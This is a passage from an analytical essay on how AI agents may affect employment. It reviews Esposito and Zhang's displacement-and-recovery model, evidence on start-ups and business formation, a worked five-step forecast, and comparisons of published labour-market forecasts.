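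| Firms | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating before 1977 | −5.0 (1.8) | −9.4 (6.6) |
| Entered in 1977 or later | +0.8 (1.3) | +5.9 (7.2) |
| All firms | −4.1 (2.1) | −3.5 (9.8) |

The early loss at existing firms is fairly clear. The US was in recession in 1982, but the gap was still about 5 points in 1985, well into the recovery. The later gain at new firms is much less certain, because the estimate is 5.9 with a standard error of 7.2, which is compatible with no gain.

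Even the positive sign of the estimate for new firms depends on the method. The table compares industries within the same broad sector, such as manufacturing. Without that restriction or any other controls, new firms in more exposed industries had 17.6 points less employment by 1998. The restriction is sensible, because manufacturing declined relative to services for many reasons besides automation. But the computing era is better evidence that losses come early than that gains follow.

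### How the model works

In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI when the computing power and human checking cost less than having a person do it. AI does 20% of tasks at the start, and each of those still needs a fifth of the human time. New products begin as unfinished projects. Founders supply most of the development work themselves, some projects fail, and the rest need hired staff once they reach the market. The model counts paid hours, not jobs, and leaves out founders' own time:

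hired hours = hours per unit × units produced + upkeep of products + paid development.

When AI improves, the hours of work needed per unit of output fall immediately, but firms need time to win more customers for their existing products. Esposito and Zhang assume that firms close half the gap between their current and desired output in about three and a half years.

One simulation combines a 50% improvement in how efficiently AI uses computing power with a 25% fall in the basic effort of starting a project. The result depends heavily on how quickly the efficiency gain spreads.

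| Time for the gain to spread | Largest fall in hired hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 4.6% | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 1.1% | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 0.4% | 6.1 |
| 7 years | 0.2% | 6.9 |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 7.3 |

When an improvement is gradual, existing firms can expand and new products can reach the market while the labour savings are still growing. The same improvement therefore cuts hours worked by 4.6% if it is sudden, but by only about a quarter of a percent if it takes seven years. In both cases, hours are about 0.3% above their starting level after 15 years.

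### The assumptions behind the dip

The dip in hours is deep because existing firms need time to sell more, not because new products arrive slowly. When Esposito and Zhang let existing products expand immediately, a sudden gain cuts hours by only 0.07%, even though new products take as long to develop as before. If existing firms never expand, new products still restore the lost hours, but this takes 11 years.

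Flexible wages also help the recovery. In the sudden case, real wages drop by 9.2% at once, which encourages firms to expand. In the model, everyone who wants to work at the going wage can do so. In practice, employers rarely cut pay that fast, so an actual recovery would probably take longer and involve more layoffs.

The model's eventual gain in hours comes almost entirely from its assumption that AI makes it easier for founders to start projects. In the version where existing products expand immediately, easier project starts alone leave hours 0.30% higher after 15 years, while more efficient AI alone leaves them 0.03% lower.

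Whether and when hours recover also depends on how people respond to being richer. In the main version, a 1% rise in consumption makes people want to work about 0.3% fewer hours at a given wage. If this income effect is 0.5% instead, hours do not recover within 25 years of a sudden gain. At year 15 they are still 0.5% below their starting level, even though consumption is 5.5% higher. With no income effect, hours recover within a year and end up 2.4% higher.

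In the stronger case, the long-run loss comes from people choosing more leisure. Pessimists who expect partial compensation expect it for other reasons, such as customers not buying enough to keep everyone employed. The model therefore helps in judging whether compensation will be slow, but it is little help in judging whether weak demand will make it partial.

### The net reinstatement ratio

To track the balance, Esposito and Zhang propose a net reinstatement ratio:

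paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours displaced from existing work,

with both counted from the same base year. A ratio above 1 means that new activities use more paid hours than automation has removed. In the example with 10 lost jobs, and assuming equal hours per job, the ratio is 0.4 after two years and 1.2 after six, so it means little without a date.

Nobody can observe the displaced hours directly, but Esposito and Zhang made a rough historical estimate for 1990 to 2018 by comparing jobs in new job titles with jobs lost. The new titles accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time jobs. Occupations that shrank lost 11.1 million jobs, which gives a ratio of 2.9 new jobs to each job lost. If the losses also include occupations that grew more slowly than total employment, they come to 29.6 million and the ratio is 1.1. Neither ratio isolates the effect of automation,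 and nobody has yet estimated the ratio for AI.

Delays in recording new work can also make the ratio look too low. Payroll statistics quickly show job cuts at existing firms but leave out founders and contractors. If new work takes an average of one to three years to appear in the records, the simulated dip of 0.23% looks like 0.6% to 1.0%, and the recovery appears up to five years late.

Work outside payrolls is growing. The number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. But most of these businesses are part-time, and the trend predates ChatGPT. Shoemaker (2025) traces it back to 2012 in *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year*.

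### US job flows since ChatGPT

Esposito and Zhang also compared 72 US industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. They found no link between exposure to language models and jobs gained at new establishments or lost at existing ones. Total employment growth was lower by 0.85% of 2019 employment (standard error 0.98) for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

This result cannot distinguish their model from no effect. The estimate could easily be off by 2 points in either direction, while the model predicts a fall in total hours of only 0.23% if AI's efficiency gain spreads over seven years, which they consider close to the observed pace. Total payrolls show no visible break, which counts against a sudden loss of 4.6%, although the recovery from the pandemic makes the underlying trend hard to read.

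They expect any effect to appear within occupations and in the hiring of young workers before it appears in industry totals. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, which fits that prediction, but the cause is still disputed.

### New firms in exposed industries

There is better evidence that AI has increased the number of new firms. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) ranks US industries by their exposure to AI, measured by how often people use Claude for the kinds of tasks their workers do. After the release of ChatGPT, the number of new firms grew by about 20% more in industries with above-median exposure. Start-ups in the more exposed categories had nearly 25% fewer employees at the end of their founding year. Total employment at firms in their first two years still rose by 7.4%, and employment at older firms did not change significantly.

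These figures come from different data and are not fully consistent. If 20% more firms each had 25% fewer employees, employment would fall by 10% (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9), not rise by 7.4%. The 25% estimate comes from a database in which technology start-ups are heavily represented, so the typical new firm probably shrank by less. The 7.4% is the most useful figure because it is based on a direct count of jobs in official records. But very young firms are a small part of the economy. If they employ 5% of an industry's workers (an assumed share), a 7.4% rise adds about 0.4% to the industry's employment.

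Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found both losses and gains even among start-ups. They followed 94,789 firms founded between 2018 and 2021. Within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, employment fell at firms whose staff did more work that AI could do. The estimated fall is 8% for a firm whose tasks are all exposed to AI, which implies 2% to 3% for a typical start-up. In the more exposed markets, about 6% more start-ups then formed, though they were 7% smaller on average. By early 2025, total start-up employment in these markets was 0.5% lower, statistically indistinguishable from no change.

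Compensation was therefore fairly quick and nearly complete within this group, but it was slower for the people who lost their jobs. About half of the workers who left took around six months to find another job, and many accepted lower pay. Start-ups may also be a favourable case, because investors can quickly move money into new ones.

### How many new businesses become employers

The Census Bureau expects only about 5% of the business applications Americans filed in September 2026 to lead to a firm with employees within four quarters, or 29,022 of 534,947 (*Business Formation Statistics*, 2026). Both numbers fell in October, to 27,867 and 501,609, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*.

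The expected number of new employers has grown, but AI can explain only part of the rise. The monthly figures in *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, add up to about 258,000 in 2019, 319,000 in 2022 and 349,000 in 2025. Two-thirds of the increase since 2019 had happened by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 total is only about 1% above the 2006 total.

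These projections rely on what earlier applicants did, so they will be too high if founders now hire less, as recent filings suggest. *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that solo filings have more than doubled since 2019, while filings by businesses that plan to pay wages are below their 2019 level. Full-time business owners have stayed at about 6.1% of working Americans, so many of the new businesses are probably sidelines.

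### Whether start-ups stay small

Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, which uses the payroll company's own data, reports that in AI-enabled industries, start-ups founded in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees after a year than similar firms founded in 2023. If start-ups are only delaying hiring, the jobs they create will be slow to offset losses elsewhere, and if they stay small, the offset may also be partial.

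Older start-ups have become smaller too. *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* (Neville, Dowd and Steinfeld, 2026) uses data from Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups. Average headcount at Series B, an early growth round of investment, fell from 53 to 45. At the later Series D, it fell by 29% from its 2023 peak, to 131. *Startup Funding Rose 64 Percent While Hiring Fell 10 Percent* (Walker, 2026) bases the figures in its title on more than 50,000 American start-ups over three years. At the earlier Series A round, technology start-ups raised about $160,000 per employee in 2020 and more than $320,000 in 2025, and they also hired more slowly afterwards, according to Revelio Labs' *Startups Are Hiring Less and Raising More* (2025).

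AI is not the only explanation. Carta's *Is AI Actually Taking Startup Jobs Data From 2019 to 2024*, an analyst's post, attributes most of the decline from 2022 to 2023 to tighter spending. Start-ups may also use more consultants and offshore workers, who receive no shares and so do not appear in Carta's records. In China, *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that new firms in areas with more AI expertise started with executive teams that were smaller after ChatGPT's release, but only by 0.8% from an average of two people. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Marchesi and Tang in which new firms in industries suited to AI were more likely to survive and grow.

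The simulated recovery depends on the assumption that new products need as much labour per unit as existing products made with AI. If AI-era start-ups need less, new products will replace fewer of the lost hours than the model predicts. Smaller teams alone don't show that they need less, because a start-up with fewer employees may also have lower sales. But Gupta and colleagues found that exposed start-ups became more likely to have high sales per employee, which suggests that they need less labour for the same sales.

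### If agents spread faster

Esposito and Zhang's mild result depends on the technology taking seven years to spread, and agents could spread faster. The share of US employers using any kind of AI rose from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in October 2026. Many firms already pay for models that can work as agents, so they may only need to connect these models to their systems and reorganise the work.

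If the same efficiency gain took two years, the simulated dip would be 1.1%, or 11 of every 1,000 paid hours, and would last about four years. The dip would be 0.5% if existing firms could close half of their output gap in one year, and 1.9% if they could not expand at all. Its depth therefore depends on how fast agents save labour relative to how fast firms find new sales. Agents can speed up product development, but customers may still take as long as they do now to switch suppliers, and regulators may take as long to approve a drug.

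According to Esposito and Zhang, a dip of more than 1% would have shown up as a stall in total payrolls, and there was no such stall by early 2026. But their data end before the latest agents appeared.

The simulation also assumes that AI improves once and then stops. If agents keep improving, each new saving can arrive before firms have made up for the last one. Suppose agents remove 10 jobs every year, and each group of 10 takes five years to replace, at 2 jobs a year. Just after each new cut, the total shortfall settles at

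10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 jobs.

A shortfall like this would look permanent in employment data, even though new work replaces every lost job within five years.

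## Turning the estimates into a forecast

A numerical forecast of job losses has to combine the labour that agents save, the new sales they make possible and how long those sales take to arrive. Some of these figures can come from estimates for earlier innovations, and the rest must come from data on agents or from assumptions.

### A forecast in five steps

Take an invented industry with 100,000 office workers.

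The forecaster first chooses a level (firm, industry or economy) and a horizon. This example covers the industry after three years and measures the difference from a baseline in which nobody uses agents.

The next step is to estimate how much of the industry uses agents, and for what. Share of employment is a better measure than share of firms, because large firms tend to adopt first. In the US survey, the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of the workers. Suppose 60,000 people work at firms that use agents only in existing processes, 20,000 at firms that also use them to launch new services, and 20,000 at firms without agents.

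The next step is to estimate the labour saving, which should be measured per unit of finished output. Among the developers on GitHub, for example, labour fell by 64% per saved code change but by only 23% per release. If agents save 10% of labour at every firm that uses them, the industry needs 8,000 fewer people for the same output.

The fourth step is to estimate sales from new services and the labour they need. Suppose sales of the new services equal 15% of the previous sales of the firms that launch them, and the new services need 20% less labour per euro of sales than the old ones did (β = 0.8). They create 20,000 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 2,400 jobs. If a third of these sales replace sales of existing services in the industry, about 900 existing jobs disappear, leaving a net gain of 1,500.

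Finally, the forecaster adds compensation from lower prices, using the break-even rule. If labour is 60% of unit cost and the agent adds 2% to that unit cost, unit cost falls by a net 4%. Firms pass on 80% of that, so prices fall by 3.2%, and with a market elasticity of 1, sales rise by 3.2%. The extra sales eventually add about 2,300 jobs. If half of those sales arrive within three years, the gain by then is about 1,150 jobs.

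| Step | Jobs after three years |
|---|---|
| Labour saved in existing work | −8,000 |
| New services, net of sales they replace | +1,500 |
| Lower prices, half of the eventual effect | +1,150 |
| Total | −5,350 |

Employment is therefore about 5% lower than it would have been without agents. Halving the labour saving would reduce the loss to about 2,250 jobs, and tripling the sales of new services would reduce it to about 2,350. None of the inputs was measured, so the example shows only how to combine them.

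Estimates of displacement and output growth must also measure output the same way. Harrison and colleagues measured displacement using the value of sales, which misses savings that firms pass on to customers. In the earlier example of a firm with a 10% saving, their method gives 4% displacement and a 3% rise in sales, which correctly implies a 1% fall in employment. A forecaster who combined the 4% with the 9% rise in units would wrongly predict a 5% gain.

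The German coefficients cover two years, so multiplying them by five to get a ten-year forecast assumes that firms make a new saving of the same size every two years.

### Two changes to the German figures

The decomposition for German manufacturing shows which of these inputs matter most. Between 1998 and 2000, the productivity trend, process-only innovation, old products at firms without new ones, and product innovators' net sales contributed

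−7.5 − 0.6 + 6.0 + 8.0 = 5.9% employment growth.

Suppose first that agents raise the share of process-only innovators from 10.2% of firms to 50%. With the same displacement effect of 6.2%, these firms would contribute 0.5 × −6.2 = −3.1 percentage points to employment growth, and employment would grow by 3.4% instead of 5.9%. This is an extreme change because only 51.7% of the firms had no new product, so nearly all of them would have to introduce a new process.

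Now leave the process share alone and let new products need less labour. Product innovators were 48.4% of firms, and their new products brought in 34.5% of their original sales. Averaged over all firms, that is 0.484 × 34.5 = 16.7 points of new sales, which a β of 1.01 turns into 16.9 points of employment growth. If β were 0.6, new products would add only 10.0 points, and total employment would fall by about 1%. It would stay level at a β of

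1.01 − 5.9 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 0.66.

| Case | Process-only innovation | New products, before lost sales of old ones | Employment growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual figures | −0.6 | +16.9 | +5.9% |
| Process-only share of 50% | −3.1 | +16.9 | +3.4% |
| β of 0.86 | −0.6 | +14.4 | +3.4% |
| β of 0.66 | −0.6 | +11.0 | 0% |
| β of 0.6 | −0.6 | +10.0 | −1.0% |

Moving 40% of all firms into the process-only group has the same effect as lowering β to 0.86, the value Arenas Díaz and colleagues obtained after correcting for publication bias. So even the uncertainty about past values of β matters as much as a fivefold increase in the process-only share. The forecast depends more on whether new products still need people than on whether agents count as process or product innovation.

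The process label matters so little partly because past process innovations saved little labour. With half of the firms in the process-only group, a displacement effect of 13% instead of 6.2% would also reduce employment growth to zero. If agents save that much labour, the size of the saving deserves as much attention as β.

Both calculations are illustrations rather than predictions, because they apply to German manufacturers in a boom and hold everything else fixed, including sales, which would probably change. In the data, sales of old products grew 9.6 percentage points faster at process-only innovators than at non-innovators. If the additional process innovators gained as much, employment growth would rise to about 7.2%, although they could hardly all gain that much by taking customers from one another. Similarly, a product that needs 40% less labour would probably be cheaper and sell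 better. Sales of new products would have to be 68% higher to offset a β of 0.6 (1.01 ÷ 0.6 = 1.68).

### Reasons not to carry the estimates over

Harrison and colleagues studied mostly small innovations during strong growth, but agents may bring large ones during a slump. In the recessions that Dachs and colleagues studied, product innovators' net contribution to employment was negative even though β stayed close to 1. A forecaster who reuses Harrison and colleagues' sales figures along with β therefore assumes another boom.

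Harrison and colleagues also assume that a new process saves every input in equal proportion, which overstates how easily higher demand from lower prices would offset job losses from agents. With a demand elasticity of 1.5 and full pass-through of savings to prices, the German saving of 6.2% would raise employment by about 3%. If the process saved 6.2% of labour but no other input, and labour were 60% of unit cost, employment would fall by about 0.6%, before counting the cost of the agent.

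The most serious objection is that a firm can also use agents to make and sell its new products. In German manufacturing, the labour needed for old products fell by about 7% over the two years, yet new products still needed as much labour as the old ones had needed at the start. Agents could reduce both. Suppose they cut the labour for every product, old and new, by a further 10%. The trend falls by 10 points and β falls from 1.01 to 0.91, which takes away another 1.7. With sales unchanged, employment growth is

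5.9 − 10 − 1.7 = −5.8%.

A forecast that treats agents as a process innovation with the usual β would omit the 1.7 points. It would omit more in industries that depend more on new products, or if agents are better at new work than at reorganising old work.

### Reasons to use them anyway

β has long been close to 1, in rich and poor countries, in booms and recessions, and over years in which firms adopted computers and the internet. Like AI agents, those technologies could help firms make new products with fewer people, but β did not fall sharply. The estimates also reflect what firms did, including their delays and failed projects, which a list of tasks that AI could do leaves out.

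Forecasts built on such lists have predicted job losses poorly. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of the US jobs of 2010 could be fully automated within one or two decades, as Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German study of AI and jobs. Yet US employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The estimate was of what was technically possible, so this growth does not refute it, but it does show that technical potential can far exceed job losses. Zika and colleagues also cite German research in which occupations with many automatable tasks did not lose jobs, although they tended to grow more slowly than others.

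The objections are stronger against the old coefficients than against the equation. Whatever the technology, employment depends on the labour needed for existing work, sales of new products and the labour needed to make them. A sensible forecaster would keep the equation, replace the old process coefficient with savings measured at firms that use agents, and try a range of values for β. A β of 1 is a reasonable starting point because it has the best record, but recent data show smaller start-ups and rising sales per employee, which are a reason to try lower values too.

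### Forecasts that count existing tasks

Published forecasts differ widely, partly because they treat new products differently. Estimates of exposure leave new products out. *How Exposed Is the German Job Market to AI?* cites two well-known estimates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that about 40% of jobs worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are exposed to AI, and Goldman Sachs projected that generative AI could automate up to 25% of work hours. Neither figure includes compensating job gains, so neither is a forecast of job losses. The IMF expected about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit from AI, so many exposed workers may gain.

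The Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its own AI exposure categories in August 2026, but they do not show which jobs will disappear. TechInformed explains that they rank occupations relative to one another, from low to very high exposure, using three measures of what AI could do and two of how people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot.

A forecast can account for demand as well as exposure. The model in *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) combines exposure with whether AI replaces or helps workers in an occupation, how much demand grows when the occupation's output becomes cheaper, and how easily people can change jobs. It predicts that language models will raise real income by 8.7%. Scientific technicians' share of employment falls by about 2.5%, while the share of mechanics and transport workers rises by almost 1.5%. The model includes compensation through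 lower prices, but the summary of it doesn't mention new products. It predicts how employment shifts between occupations but not how many jobs the economy gains or loses overall.

Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), an influential sceptical forecast, uses the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on them to estimate the productivity gain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports Acemoglu's result as about 0.07 percentage points of extra total factor productivity growth a year. He thought most exposed tasks were either of low value or could not yet be automated reliably.

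That calculation covers savings on existing tasks but not sales of new products, and it forecasts productivity rather than employment. Its assumptions about what AI could reliably do also predate agents that can finish a week's work. Even in 2024 the result depended heavily on such assumptions. Aghion and Bunel, who also started from estimates of exposed tasks, arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks are profitable to automate.

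### Forecasts that ask employers and experts

An employer who expects to cut staff has presumably considered the firm's future sales, including sales of new products. Employers' survey answers therefore reflect the effects of both process and product innovation, but only at existing firms, and they don't show how much each contributes.

The best-known example is the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report* (2025), which puts displacement at 92 million jobs. This figure doesn't subtract the jobs employers are expected to add, which the report estimates separately, and it reflects trends other than AI. The estimates include compensation only as far as employers foresee it. An employer may expect to win customers with a cheaper service without considering that competitors plan the same, so employers' combined expectations can imply more sales than the market will provide.

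Smaller surveys show how quickly expectations can change. The ifo Institute's *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* (2025) reported that the share of firms expecting AI to cut jobs was above a third in industry and just under 30% in trade. Some IT service firms expected their staff to grow by more than 10%. By June 2026, about half of German firms considered AI-related cuts possible, according to Euro Security's *AI is transforming workforce planning* (2026). The two results are not directly comparable, because a firm can consider cuts possible without expecting them. Both surveys also measure the share of firms, not the share of jobs. If half of all firms cut 2% of their staff and the rest kept theirs unchanged, employment would fall by about 1%.

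Karger and colleagues asked about the whole economy instead. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 ordinary Americans between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, under three scenarios for AI's capabilities in 2030.

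In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and the experts' median forecast is that participation falls from about 62% to 55% by 2050. The 10th to 90th percentile range is 45.5% to 61.0%. The experts attribute about half of the fall to AI, or around 10 million jobs. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives medians of 57.0% for moderate progress and 59.2% for slow progress.

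The survey leaves new products and compensation to each respondent's judgement, and experts seem to differ on these. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from differing beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, not about how fast AI will improve. Better forecasts of what agents can do would therefore settle only a small part of the dispute. Labour force participation also understates the harm, because people who lose their jobs and keep looking for work still count as participating.

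### Forecasts that model the whole economy

The official US projections mostly extend past trends. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow 3.5%, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, which is about a third of the previous decade's growth rate. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, partly because of AI. Professional, scientific and technical services would gain 926,700 jobs, driven by demand for AI systems, research and consulting. Data processing and related computing services would gain 120,400.

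New products therefore appear in the projections as higher demand in the industries that supply AI. For the economy as a whole, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the method assumes productivity and technology will advance as they have in the past, which in effect assumes that compensation will work about as well as before. The bureau considered agents, but it adjusts for new technologies only where it finds convincing evidence of a change. It calls the uncertainty about AI very high and says the projections show what would happen under its assumptions and are not a forecast. Because they compare only 2025 with 2035, they wouldn't show employment falling and recovering in between.

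Zika and colleagues come closest to the approach in this section, because they model labour savings and new products separately. They assume that over 15 years AI raises labour productivity by 10% overall, and by 5% to 20% in individual industries, depending on how fast they adopt it. They also assume that new business models increase demand by 6.3% to 25%, though not in every industry, and that firms save up to 15% on materials and other purchased inputs.

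Mönnig, Zika and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence*, an English paper on the same scenario, report these results for Germany:

| Year of the scenario | Jobs compared with no AI surge |
|---|---|
| 1 | +50,000 |
| 5 | almost −100,000 |
| 10 | about −80,000 |
| 15 | about 0 |

By year 15, AI has removed about 800,000 jobs and created about as many. IT and information services have 110,000 more workers, and business services, which include call centres and secretarial work, have 120,000 fewer. The early gain in jobs comes from building data centres, preparing data and developing new business models. In Esposito and Zhang's model, losses come first instead.

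The balanced result follows partly from the assumptions. In a fast-adopting industry that gets both effects in full, demand grows by 25% and output per worker by 20%, so employment would rise by about 4% (1.25 ÷ 1.2 = 1.04) before counting any other effects. Industries that adopt AI quickly also get their new sales quickly, so the model includes little of the delay between savings and new products. The rest of the model is unchanged, so sales from the new business models seem to need roughly as much labour as an industry's other sales, which is equivalent to a β of about 1 after the productivity gain.

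The researchers acknowledge that much depends on this. They expect clearly worse employment results in every year if German firms fail to develop new business models or fall behind foreign competitors.

| Forecast | New products | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure estimates | Left out | Left out |
| Carpena and Galle | No separate effect | Lower prices, and workers changing occupations |
| Acemoglu (2024) | Left out of the main estimate | No employment forecast |
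| World Economic Forum | Whatever employers expect | Whatever employers expect |
| Karger and colleagues | Whatever respondents expect | Whatever respondents expect |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Higher demand in industries that supply AI | In line with the past |
| Zika and colleagues | Up to 25% more demand in 15 years | Lower prices, exports, investment and higher incomes |

None of these forecasts varies how much labour new products need, even though this figure changed the German decomposition most. Zika and colleagues could test its effect by rerunning their scenario with new business models that need, say, 40% less labour.

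### Indicators that would change the forecast

A forecaster can update the inputs as data arrive. The table shows which way each indicator would move a forecast of employment.

| Indicator | Fewer jobs if | More jobs if |
|---|---|---|
| β at firms that use agents | It falls well below 1 | It stays near 1 |
| New-product sales at those firms | They mostly replace other firms' sales | The whole market grows |
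| Labour per unit of finished output | It falls faster than sales grow | Sales grow faster than it falls |
| Prices of services that use agents | Costs fall but prices do not | Prices fall and customers buy much more |
| Spread of agents among firms | It speeds up | It slows, giving sales time to catch up |
| Job postings and junior hiring | They keep falling at firms with agents | They recover |
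| Employment at new firms | Start-ups stay small as their sales grow | They hire as earlier start-ups did |
| Esposito and Zhang's net reinstatement ratio | It stays below 1 | It rises above 1 |

Some early evidence points towards fewer jobs. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares firms' exposure to agents with their later job postings. For each standard deviation of additional exposure, growth in postings was 1.6% lower over three months, 3.0% over six and 4.2% over nine. The link remained after controlling for exposure to AI in general, which is some of the first evidence that agents have a separate effect. However, these estimates control only for the time period, so they may partly reflect industries that were doing badly for other reasons. Fewer postings can also mean that fewer people are leaving their jobs.

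Official data on occupations show a smaller change. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. These occupations have about 10 million jobs, and would have had about 100,000 more if they had grown at the average rate. They include medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast, so employment in the other occupations combined fell by more than 0.2%.

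Some indicators in the table take longer to observe than others. Postings can fall within months of a firm installing an agent, but estimating β requires a survey of sales over several years, and a start-up's eventual size takes even longer to observe. A forecaster who updates only on the fastest data will therefore tend to be too pessimistic at first. Waiting for the slow data risks too much optimism, because the forecaster may discover that new products need few people only after the old jobs have gone.
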